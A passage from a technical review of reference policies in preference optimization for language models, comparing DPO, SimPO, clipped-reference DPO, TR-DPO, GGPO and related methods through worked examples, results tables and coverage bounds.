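These gains depend on length normalization as well as on removing the reference. Without length normalization, SimPO's score fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% in Mistral-Instruct, below DPO both times, and its outputs became long and repetitive. Meng and colleagues also added length normalization to DPO while keeping the reference. This raised DPO's score from 15.1% to 21.0% in Mistral-Base, almost level with SimPO, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% in Mistral-Instruct. Length normalization can therefore explain nearly all of SimPO's lead in Mistral-Base, where the preferred and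 rejected responses differed a lot in length, but not in Mistral-Instruct.

### Premature satisfaction

Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's success to avoiding a mismatch between the quantity DPO trains and the one used in generation. DPO's loss depends on how far the learner's margin exceeds the reference's, but generation uses only the learner's own probabilities. After DPO, the learner still gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that the log-ratios ranked correctly.

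Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trace this to pairs on which the reference's margin is negative. In their example, β = 1, the reference's margin Δ_ref is −3 and the learner's margin Δ_θ is −1. The learner still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. But because its margin is already 2 above the reference's, DPO weights the pair by only σ(−2), or 0.119. The plain reference-free loss would weight it by σ(1), or 0.731, about six times as much. Yuan and colleagues call this early drop in DPO's weight premature satisfaction.

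A better reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues computed Δ_ref on UltraFeedback's training pairs for three versions of Llama 3 8B: raw, fine-tuned and SimPO-trained. Δ_ref was negative less often with stronger models, but it was still negative for about 45% of pairs with the SimPO-trained model.

This argument is serious because it concerns nearly half the data and improving the reference seems unlikely to settle it. There are three reasons to discount it somewhat.

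The worked case uses β = 1, while the experiments use 0.01 or 0.1. With β = 0.01, the same two margins give a weight of 0.495, and the learner's margin would have to exceed the reference's by 200 nats before the weight fell to 0.119. Gaps that large occur between responses of several hundred tokens, but on most pairs the effect is much weaker than the example suggests.

Yuan and colleagues also computed the margins from total log-probabilities, without correcting for length. If a preferred response has 400 tokens, a rejected one has 200, and the tokens in both average a log-probability of −0.5, the difference in length alone makes Δ_ref −100. Length probably accounts for some of the 45%. It isn't clear that the learner should end with a positive margin on such pairs, since raising the total probability of long text is what damaged SimPO without length normalization.

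DPO is doing what its objective requires. In the worked case, a relative margin of 2 is exactly right if 88% of judges prefer y_w. The penalized objective raises the preferred response's odds by the appropriate factor from their value under the reference, but this doesn't guarantee that the preferred response ends up more probable than the rejected one. Whether DPO stops too early depends on whether the goal is the best policy near the reference or the correct order of probabilities.

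### Clipped-reference DPO

Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise that ignores the reference wherever its margin is negative:

−log σ( β(Δ_θ − max{0, Δ_ref}) ).

They call it HyPO, but Song and colleagues had already given that name to a different method, so "clipped-reference DPO" is less confusing. The loss equals DPO's when Δ_ref is zero or more, and the plain reference-free loss when Δ_ref is negative, which raises the weight in the worked case from 0.119 to 0.731. The method still needs the reference's margins, but they can come from a cache.

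Clipping is a compromise between DPO and the plain reference-free loss. Suppose judges split evenly on a pair, and the reference's margin on it is m. DPO's loss is smallest when the learner's margin is also m, and the reference-free loss is smallest when it is zero. With clipping, the loss is smallest at m/2, because clipping uses the reference's margin for the half of the recorded choices that agree with the reference and zero for the other half. No single reference policy has both margins on the same pair, so DPO's derivation from a KL penalty no longer applies.

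The main results combine clipping with two other changes, a SimPO-trained model as the reference and an extra margin of 10 on every pair. With all three, Llama 3 8B in the Base setting scored 34.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 24.3% for DPO and 30.7% for SimPO. Yuan and colleagues also compared DPO with a clipped version that used the same starting model, reference and settings. Clipping alone raised the score from 24.3% to 28.8%, which is less than half of the 10.4-point gain and still below SimPO. Adding a likelihood term to DPO instead of clipping raised the score only to 26.1%. Clipping also increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%.

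Clipping can make wrong labels more harmful. If an annotator marked the worse response as preferred, the reference may have a negative margin on the pair because it correctly assigns a higher probability to the better response. DPO then gives the pair a low weight, which limits the damage, while clipped-reference DPO gives it more weight. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that most labels are reliable.

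### A controlled comparison

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* tests removing the reference policy from the DPO loss without adding anything to the loss. It compares DPO with this reference-free loss, using the best β for each, on the same fine-tuned Mistral 7B model and the same set of about 64,000 preference pairs.

| | AlpacaEval 2 score | Pairs in the right order | Mean output length | Best β |
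|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| Plain reference-free loss | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |

The reference-free model ordered more pairs correctly than the DPO model, but its answers were worse and twice as long. This counts against the idea that DPO's problem is the order of its probabilities, since a model can rank two given responses well and still write poor ones.

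The best β for the reference-free loss was 10,000 times the best β for DPO. At β = 100, a pair's weight drops below 1% once the learner's margin reaches 0.05, so training on a pair almost stops as soon as the pair is in the right order. A large β seems to partly replace the reference by limiting how far the margins can grow. The extra length came from the probabilities the reference-free models gave to the token that ends a response. These were more extreme than the DPO models' probabilities and differed less between preferred and rejected responses.

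The same experiments included a loss whose reference is given the response but not the prompt. The model trained with this loss scored 13.63, with a mean output length of 389. Even without the prompt, the reference kept outputs to a reasonable length, though it added little to the score.

The comparison did not include SimPO, which corrects for length, so these findings do not refute it. The result agrees with Meng and colleagues' test, in which SimPO without length normalization did worse than DPO. Both studies suggest that a method without a reference needs another way to control length.

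### Losses in mathematics

Besides running chat benchmarks, which measure what preference training is meant to improve, Meng and colleagues tested abilities it was not meant to change. The largest losses were on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
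| Starting model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

SimPO reduced mathematics performance in all four settings, but so did DPO, and in two of them the drops were about equal. Keeping Δ_ref in the loss was therefore not enough to prevent the decline. CPO and ORPO, which have likelihood terms, did much better on mathematics overall but worse on chat. In the Llama-3-Instruct setting, both scored below 29% on AlpacaEval 2, against 44.7% for SimPO. Adding a likelihood term to SimPO, in the run with relabelled data, raised GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%.

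After users complained about the released Llama 3 model, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower learning rates and tested it on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat benchmark score by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by nearly 20. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell, from 62.3% to 54.9%. With no penalty in the loss, the learning rate had to limit how far the model moved, as β normally does. It is a crude substitute because it limits all movement, whether or not the movement is useful.

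SimPO does not always lower GSM8K accuracy. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was 87.4% before training and between 87.4% and 88.3% after SimPO at three learning rates up to 10⁻⁶. Meng and colleagues could not explain why the two model families behaved so differently. In Yuan and colleagues' more recent runs on Llama-3-Instruct, the losses were small, with accuracy falling from 74.8% to 73.5% with DPO, 71.3% with SimPO and 70.3% with clipped-reference DPO.

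### Online training

If SimPO is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on fixed data, the same objective should also work when the learner generates its own responses. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, a standard task. A reward model scored each summary the learner wrote. One group of runs subtracted the usual KL penalty from that score. The other added an entropy bonus, −(β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x), at six strengths. Both groups used the same optimizer and applied the extra term in the same way. GPT-4o-mini then compared the summaries with human-written ones.

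With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for all three sizes. With the entropy bonus, every model at that rate soon over-optimized, meaning the reward model's scores kept rising while the summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero, so the bonus wasn't what kept it stable. The 6.9-billion model was also stable at 10⁻⁷. The 2.8-billion model failed at both 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its starting point.

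The KL penalty and the entropy bonus respond to drift in opposite ways. If the learner gives a strange response one time in ten and the reference gives it one time in a million, the KL penalty lowers its reward by β · log(100,000), or 11.5β, and the deduction grows as the response becomes more common. The entropy bonus, before length normalization, raises its reward by 2.3β. The bonus shrinks as the response becomes more common, but it depends only on how probable the response is now, so nothing pulls the learner back towards the starting model. A strange response and a sensible one get the same bonus if they are equally likely.

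Two further tests support this account. Reducing the clipping range from the default 0.2 to 10⁻⁴, which limits each update more tightly, did not prevent the 2.8-billion-parameter model from failing. Reversing the sign of the entropy bonus, so that training reduced entropy, prevented over-optimization in the 1-billion-parameter model at 10⁻⁶ but did not produce stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Low entropy is therefore not a general substitute for a reference either.

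Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable could be chance. The broader contrast is harder to dismiss because the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at all six bonus strengths, but the evidence comes from one task and one family of older models.

### Why offline training hides the problem

In online training, deleting the KL penalty removes the only term that compares the learner's own responses with the starting model's. DPO's loss has no such term, so deleting the reference from it removes much less.

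Fixed data also prevent a feedback loop. In online training, if the reward model overrates an odd phrase, the learner produces it more often and collects more reward, which reinforces the phrase further. Offline, the learner is never rewarded for its own outputs. The weight on each logged pair also shrinks as the learner's margin on it grows, whereas an online learner keeps being rewarded for the same phrase. The gibberish that dominates the maximum-entropy optimum never appears in a preference dataset, so offline training doesn't directly push the learner towards it.

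Çağatan and Akgün offer another explanation. During DPO training of Pythia 1B, the reference's margin stayed within a narrow range, so a constant like SimPO's γ could replace it without much loss. Their evidence is thin because they plotted batch averages, which hide differences between pairs. Yuan and colleagues found that the sign of Δ_ref varies across the dataset, which suggests that those differences are substantial.

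Offline training can still fail in the same way if the steps are large enough. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B on the summarization data with SimPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO on this task. The model over-optimized at every target margin they tried, including zero, and more so at larger margins. SimPO worked well at 2 × 10⁻⁷, one fifth of that learning rate.

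## Fixed, ageing and refreshed references

A developer who keeps a reference must decide whether to replace it during training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that preference training almost always compares the learner with the initial fine-tuned model throughout. A fixed reference ages as the learner moves away from it, but its probabilities remain correct, unlike those in a mismatched cache. The reference's age is also separate from the age of the response data.

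Critics of ageing references argue that an old reference holds back learning, because it penalizes the learner for moving away from a model it has long outperformed. They also argue that an old reference stops protecting the starting behaviour, because the learner has moved too far for the comparison to matter. The usual remedy is to refresh the reference by replacing it with a recent copy of the learner, which addresses the first problem but makes the second worse.

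Under the penalized objective, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the rewards for a prompt differ by at most R, the odds of one response over another can change by a factor of at most exp(R/β). With a fixed reference, this limit applies to the whole run, regardless of its length. After a refresh, the limit applies relative to the new reference, and the objective no longer includes the starting model.

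The second complaint applies more strongly to DPO, where the reference hardly matters once a pair's weight is close to zero. But by then training on the pair has nearly stopped. Refreshing the reference returns the pair's weight to one half, so training on it resumes.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, saw a fixed reference both limit learning and prevent reward collapse when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with PPO. With a KL penalty towards the original model, the KL and the reward both levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose at first, then collapsed as the KL shot up.

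### The composition rule

How much of the limit refreshing gives up can be calculated. Suppose every round of training reaches the exact optimum for its reference, and the result becomes the next reference. Let π₀ be the starting model and write ∝ for "proportional to", which hides the normalizing constants. The first two rounds give

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β).

Each further round adds another r/β to the exponent, so after T rounds

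π_T ∝ π₀ · exp(Tr/β) = π₀ · exp( r / (β/T) ).

This is the solution for a single round at strength β/T with the starting model as the reference. Zhang and Zhang (2026) give the rule in this form in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*. The rule holds only if the reward and β stay the same throughout.

For example, suppose a response starts with a probability of 1%, its reward is 1 higher than every other response's, and β = 1. Each round then multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7.

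| Rounds | Probability | KL from the starting model | KL from that round's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 4.6 | 0.003 |

With a fixed reference, the probability would stay at 2.7% no matter how long training ran. With ten rounds, it reaches the same value as one round at β = 0.1. Training logs normally show the figure in the last column, because the software compares the learner with the current reference. That figure never exceeds about 0.12 and is almost zero by the tenth round, even though the learner is then 4.6 nats from where it began.

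In DPO, the target margin on each pair is Δ_ref + g/β, where Δ_ref is the reference's margin and g is the reward gap. Each refresh on the same data adds another g/β to the target, in effect counting the same votes again. If 73% of judges prefer one response and β = 0.1, one round should raise the margin by 10 and five rounds by 50. A single round with the same β would have a target increase of 50 if 99.3% of judges had agreed.

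### The GGPO ablation

The clearest recent test of refreshing comes from Zhang and Zhang's own method, Gibbs-gap policy optimization (GGPO), which they published in October 2026. It trains on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. GGPO uses the fact that, at the optimum of the penalized objective, the adjusted reward

R = r − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

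is the same for every response to a prompt. The software samples eight responses to a problem, computes R for each, and minimizes

β log( mean of exp(R/β) ) − mean of R.

This quantity is never negative and is zero only when all eight adjusted rewards are equal.

Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates with β = 0.01 and compared GGPO with AGRO and GRPO. AGRO minimizes the variance of the same adjusted rewards. GRPO, a common method, raises the probability of responses that score above their group's average and has the KL penalty as a separate term. The table shows average accuracy in percent over 1,506 problems from five mathematics benchmarks.

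| Method | Fixed reference | Refresh every 160 updates | Refresh every 320 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.64 | 42.40 | 42.48 |
| AGRO | 41.48 | 45.07 | 43.86 |
| GGPO | 32.96 | 46.58 | 44.96 |

Refreshing the reference raised GGPO's score by 13.6 points, to 46.58. The fixed-reference score comes from a single run, but the three refreshed runs varied so little (a standard deviation of 0.16) that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain. Refreshing made almost no difference to GRPO, and GGPO with a fixed reference did much worse than GRPO, so much of the gain comes from repairing a weakness in how GGPO uses its reference.

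The composition rule can't explain this gain. With β = 0.01, one exact round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, which would raise accuracy close to 100% on almost any problem the model can ever solve. Before training, the model produced at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on 62.7% of the problems, so the ideal policy for the original reference would have scored at least about 62.7%. The fixed-reference run scored far lower because training didn't reach that policy.

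A likelier cause is the way GGPO weights responses. Among correct answers to the same problem, it gives the most weight to those whose probability has risen least relative to the reference. As the learner moves away from a fixed reference, these probability ratios spread out and the weight concentrates on fewer answers. In runs with β = 0.1, Zhang and Zhang measured how evenly the weight was spread among the correct answers, on a scale where 1 means equal weights. Late in training, the score was 0.69 with refreshing and 0.58 without. They don't claim that this accounts for the gain in accuracy.

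In another ablation, they removed the reference from the response weights altogether, and the model scored 45.12 in a single run. That recovers about 12 of the 13.6 points gained by refreshing. On this task, then, most of the benefit of refreshing came from removing the old reference's influence, and having a recent reference added only about 1.5 points.

The ablation does not measure how far the models moved from the starting model. Zhang and Zhang report that the learner's average log-ratio to its reference was 6.0 nats with a fixed reference and 0.6 when the reference was refreshed every 160 updates. The second figure is relative to the latest reference, so the refreshed model could easily have moved further from the start. They also averaged over filtered training responses, so neither figure is a reverse KL. They did not test a fixed reference with β below 0.01, but a smaller β seems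 unlikely to match refreshing, because lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 with a fixed reference gained only 2 points, while refreshing at β = 0.1 gained 14.5.

### Refreshing compared with a smaller β

Refreshing the reference T times and dividing β by T have the same ideal result, so in principle a developer could keep the original reference and lower β instead. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the two on language models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With the reference fixed, they lowered the strength to β/i in stage i, which gives every stage the same ideal optimum as refreshing. This beat a constant β but did not match refreshing.

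Ackermann and colleagues think refreshing the reference leads the learner to flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters barely change the reward. A reward model tends to be more accurate there, because a sharp peak in its scores is often an error that the learner has found and exploited. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens, and it doesn't cover regions that are flat but wrong. Still, they also trained models with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient and no KL penalty, and these did better than models trained with a KL penalty. Some of the benefit of refreshing may therefore have little to do with the reference.

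Other online runs can't settle this because each combined a reference reset with another change. When NVIDIA's team replaced the reference in *Scaling Up RL*, they also reset the optimizer's running averages. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes training a model to reason in a new language, with a reference reset and a KL penalty in the late stages. Performance dropped substantially in an ablation that removed both together.

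For training on fixed preference pairs, the main method is TR-DPO, where TR stands for "trust region". Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed two versions. The periodic version copies the learner into the reference every τ updates. The gradual version averages the two models' weights after every update:

new reference = α · learner + (1 − α) · old reference.

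With α = 0, this is ordinary DPO. Their experiments used α = 0.6 or 0.8, at which the reference trails the learner by less than two updates on average. The two margins then stay almost equal, so every pair keeps a weight of about one half throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues had warned that DPO without its weights can make a model degenerate. With α this high, the main limits on how far the learner moves are the learning rate and the length of the run.

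Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the curvature of the loss goes to zero as the learner's margin rises above the reference's. They suspect that a learner that has begun to lower the probability of both responses in a pair then has trouble recovering, and that the lost probability goes to text outside the data. In a toy problem with 100 random seeds, DPO did shift probability to such text, and TR-DPO reduced the shift. But the slope of the loss vanishes along with the curvature, so refreshing the reference also restores the gradient that lowered those probabilities. The toy result therefore supports their account better than the curvature argument does.

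In 2024, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested TR-DPO on Llama 3 8B in the settings that Meng and colleagues had used for SimPO. Starting from the Base model, the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with gradual updates to the reference and 27.7% with periodic ones. They also trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue at several values of β and measured the KL from the original model. At small KL, DPO and TR-DPO produced equally good answers. As the KL grew, DPO's answers got worse sooner, and their peak quality was lower than TR-DPO's. The researchers conclude that lowering β is not enough to get the same result.

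In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) did better with a fixed reference and a variable β. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates for each pair how the learner's margin would change if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. It does this without further training, by moving the learner's output scores slightly away from or towards the reference's. A pair gets the smaller β if the margin grows steadily as β falls, and the larger β if the margin grows as β rises. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next update.

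These estimates need the reference's score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so a cache of two numbers per pair is not enough. For 60,000 pairs of 300-token responses and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a full cache would take about 9 terabytes at 2 bytes per score. ε-DPO keeps its reference loaded instead.

The table compares the methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Lee and colleagues took the DPO and TR-DPO results from earlier papers.

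| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, gradual | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, periodic | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

Lee and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B on dialogue with four values of β. Both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the original model than DPO or ε-DPO did, and both performed worse than ε-DPO at equal KL. These results are compatible with Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that TR-DPO beats DPO at equal KL, but they show that a developer can relax the constraint effectively without moving the reference.

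Gorbatovski and colleagues define distance as the forward KL, and Lee and colleagues use the forward KL to track training. This weakens both comparisons, because the forward KL can miss new behaviour, which the learner can develop when the reference is refreshed often.

### An already trained model as the reference

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the starting model as the reference, by training twice. It first trains the starting model with DPO or SimPO, then goes back to the starting model and trains it again on the same data, using the first run's result as a fixed reference. Since this reference never changes, a cache of its log-probabilities can replace it.

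In the second run, the pairs start with different weights instead of all starting at one half. With β = 0.1, a pair whose margin the first run raised by 20 starts at 0.88, and one whose margin it lowered by 10 starts at 0.27. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned. This may filter out bad labels, but it also gives less weight to correct pairs that are hard to learn.

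Restarting the learner from the original model does not keep it closer to that model. If the first run used DPO and reached its target, the trained model's margin is g/β above the original model's, and the second run's target is another g/β higher. If both runs use the same β, the ideal result is the same as after one refresh.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B and report average gains of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. They tuned β for every method, so the gains probably don't just reflect a badly chosen β in ordinary DPO. However, the method requires a second training run.

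### Training in stages

Refreshing also happens as a by-product when developers train on one objective after another. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of objectives, such as harmlessness followed by helpfulness. Each stage used the previous stage's final model as the DPO reference, but the evaluations always compared the learner with the original model.

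The choice of reference changes the measured result considerably. After training on harmlessness alone, the model's average reward margin on helpfulness pairs (β times the difference between the learner's margin and the reference's) was 0.508 below the original model's. After the helpfulness stage, it was 0.283 above. The second stage gained 0.791 against its training reference, but nearly two thirds of that only reversed the loss from the first stage. On harmlessness pairs, the margin fell from 0.925 to 0.707, a loss of 0.218 against the training reference, though the model is still well ahead of the original.

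The composition rule extends to this case. If the first stage has reward r₁ and the second r₂, two exact rounds give π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β), up to a constant, so the order of the stages should make no difference. Bhandari and colleagues ran both orders, and their results are fairly close to this prediction. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the final model's margin was higher than the original model's.

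| Objective | Trained first | Trained second |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| Helpfulness | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| Verbosity | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| Coherence | 57.0 | 59.8 |

The objective trained second usually has a small advantage, but no difference exceeds 4 points. These results come from scoring fixed pairs, so they don't measure how far the models' own responses moved. Later training can also erode skills from earlier stages, and a comparison with only the original model won't always reveal the loss.

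### Refreshing within a limit

A compromise is to refresh the reference only while it stays within a set distance of the starting model. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) developed this for image-generating models in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*. When they replaced the reference every 32 updates without a limit, the model could no longer produce plausible images. They then estimated the reference's divergence from the starting model on a few preferred images from each batch, and froze the reference once the estimate passed a threshold.

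With this rule, the DPO-trained model's win rate against the original model rose from 69.4% to 78.8%, averaged over five automatic scores. The gain also reflects changes to how training treats the different steps of image generation, and with two other training methods the combined gain was about 1 point or less.

Even when the reference can only move a limited distance from the starting model, the learner can exceed that limit by moving a full round beyond the reference. In the earlier example, the response with a starting probability of 1% reaches 36% after four rounds, when the KL from the starting model is 0.99 nats. With a limit of 1 nat, the reference stops there, but the learner goes on to 60%, at a KL of 2.1 nats, more than twice the limit.

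Adding a second, permanent penalty for distance from the starting model limits the learner directly. Kang and colleagues considered this and decided against it, because they expected it to hinder exploration. Its effect is easy to work out. If the penalty towards the current reference has strength β and the one towards the starting model has strength λ, each exact round gives

log(π_new/π₀) = ( r + β · log(π_ref/π₀) ) / (β + λ) + a constant.

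Under repeated refreshing, this settles at r/λ plus a constant, the same result as a single round at strength λ. β determines only how fast the learner gets there. In the example, with β = 1 and λ = 0.2, the response would level off at 60%, however many refreshes followed. The developer would need probabilities from both the starting model and the current reference throughout training.

Nobody seems to have published a test of Kang and colleagues' rule on language models. The nearest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who kept the original model but had it rewrite each of the learner's responses with as few changes as possible. The learner then trained on the rewritten version if it earned a higher reward. Responses that needed no correction came back unchanged, so they added almost no constraint. In the experiment where training with a fixed KL penalty stalled and unconstrained training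 collapsed, this method kept the reward rising without a collapse. The KL from the original model also rose steadily, so the original model was preventing garbled text without limiting how far the learner moved.

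## Responses the preference data does not cover

A preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the responses a model could give. DPO compares the learner with the reference only on those responses, so even a correct, recent reference leaves the learner's other responses unconstrained. How much this matters depends on coverage, or how well the responses in the data represent those a given policy would produce.

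### Two learners with the same loss

Suppose the preference data compare only responses A and B, but the reference policy occasionally produces response C. Training might produce either of two policies.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| Near learner | 89.91% | 9.99% | 0.1% |
| Far learner | 9% | 1% | 90% |

Both learners make A nine times as probable as B, so their margin is log 9, or 2.20. The reference's margin is log(0.6/0.399), or 0.41. For any given β and split of votes, DPO's loss depends only on the difference between these margins, 1.79, so it is the same for both learners. With β = 1, both learners minimize the loss exactly when 86% of judges prefer A.

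Their distances from the reference are very different:

Near learner: 0.8991 · log(0.8991/0.6) + 0.0999 · log(0.0999/0.399) + 0.001 · log(0.001/0.001) ≈ 0.23

Far learner: 0.09 · log(0.09/0.6) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.399) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.001) ≈ 5.91

These are the reverse KLs in nats. In the far learner's sum, C contributes 6.12 and the other two terms are slightly negative.

Dropping the reference does not by itself distinguish the two learners, because the plain reference-free loss depends only on the learner's margin, which is 2.20 for both. SimPO's loss is also the same for both if A and B are equally long, and slightly lower for the far learner if A is longer. Adding a likelihood term, as CPO and ORPO do, separates them, because the negative log-probability of A is 0.11 for the near learner and 2.41 for the far one.

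The far learner is also the ideal policy for a particular set of rewards. It has raised the odds of C over A by a factor of 6,000 relative to the reference, which is right if C's reward is 8.7β higher than A's. With β = 0.1, that gap is 0.87, which is what we would expect if 70% of judges chose C over A, but no judge has compared the two.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) contains a similar example in which C is by far the worst response. The learner reaches a lower DPO loss than the reference even though it now mostly produces C. The example assumes unlimited data from the initial model, so the fault doesn't come from noisy estimates or from another model's responses.

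Training doesn't necessarily reach the far learner just because the loss permits it. Suppose the model kept a separate score for each response and converted the scores to probabilities with a softmax. An ordinary gradient step on the pair would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was nine times as probable as B, C would have fallen to 0.06%. If the reference had instead given A 10% and B 89.9%, the same increase in margin would have raised C to 0.16%. For C to reach 90%, something else has to raise its score, which can happen in a neural network because all responses share the same parameters.

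### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues define two kinds of coverage, both for the case where the reference is also the behaviour policy. Global coverage requires that for every policy π, every prompt x and every response y,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo.

Global coverage requires a bound, C_glo, on the ratio of a policy's probability for any response to the reference's. The bound must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the reference's rarest response, so C_glo is at least 1 divided by the reference's probability for that response. In the example, C_glo is 1,000. Local coverage requires such a bound, C_ε, only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference is at most ε. If another model wrote the data, the ratio's denominator should be that model's probability for the response.

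The table gives the local constant for the example. Shrinking A and B in proportion raises C with the least KL divergence, so the calculation shrinks them this way until it reaches the limit.

| Limit on reverse KL, in nats | Highest possible probability of C | Local coverage constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.23 | 7% | 70 |
| 2 | 39% | 390 |
| 5.91 | 90% | 900 |

A tight KL limit makes the constant much smaller than 1,000, but a loose one hardly changes it. Even at 0.23 nats, the near learner's own distance, C could become 70 times as common as before. This is why Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, treat good local coverage as a separate assumption, which a KL limit doesn't guarantee. Penalties based on the χ² divergence restrict large ratios more strongly.

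### What coverage means for DPO

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, even if the learner's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, is accurate on the reference's responses, with a mean squared error of at most ε. This assumption favours DPO, because preference data can only establish differences between rewards. If the reference gives some response zero probability, a policy can satisfy the assumption and still have an infinite reverse KL, which makes its value under the penalized objective minus infinity.

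The proof uses three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. The ideal policy π\* divides all its probability between the other two. Suppose another policy's implied rewards for those two are both too low by √ε. Its probabilities for them are π\*'s multiplied by exp(−√ε/β), so they add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes to the third response. With β = 0.1 and √ε = 0.01, the remainder is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Comparing the two covered responses cannot reveal the error, because it is the same for both. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

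They also prove that global coverage is sufficient. The DPO policy then falls short of the best achievable value of the objective by at most a constant times

C_glo · √ε.

The shortfall depends on reward errors for responses that the learner and the ideal policy produce, but the assumption limits errors only for responses that the reference produces. Each response in a pair can be up to C_glo times as likely as it is under the reference, so the mean squared error on the pair grows by a factor of at most C_glo², and its square root by at most C_glo.

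In the toy example, C_glo = 1,000, so the typical reward error must be about 0.0001 to guarantee a shortfall of no more than about 0.1. This requirement cannot realistically be met for language. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, some 100-token response has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so C_glo is at least 10⁵⁰⁰. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, had already concluded that offline methods need data covering the whole space of prompts and responses, which is extremely hard because that space is exponentially large.

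### The bound for online RLHF

RLHF can learn its reward model from the same pairs, but its KL penalty applies to responses that the learner generates. Suppose the learned reward r̂ always lies between −R′ and R′. The ideal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), so its reverse KL is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[r̂]/β − log Z ≤ ( E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] )/β ≤ 2R′/β,

where E_ref is the average over the reference's responses. The first inequality holds because Z is the reference's average of exp(r̂/β), and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The second holds because two averages of r̂ can differ by at most 2R′.

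RLHF therefore needs only local coverage, meaning coverage of policies within 2R′/β of the reference. Its shortfall is at most a constant times C_ε times the reward model's root mean squared error on the reference's responses. With equally accurate rewards, this guarantee is never worse than DPO's and can be much better.

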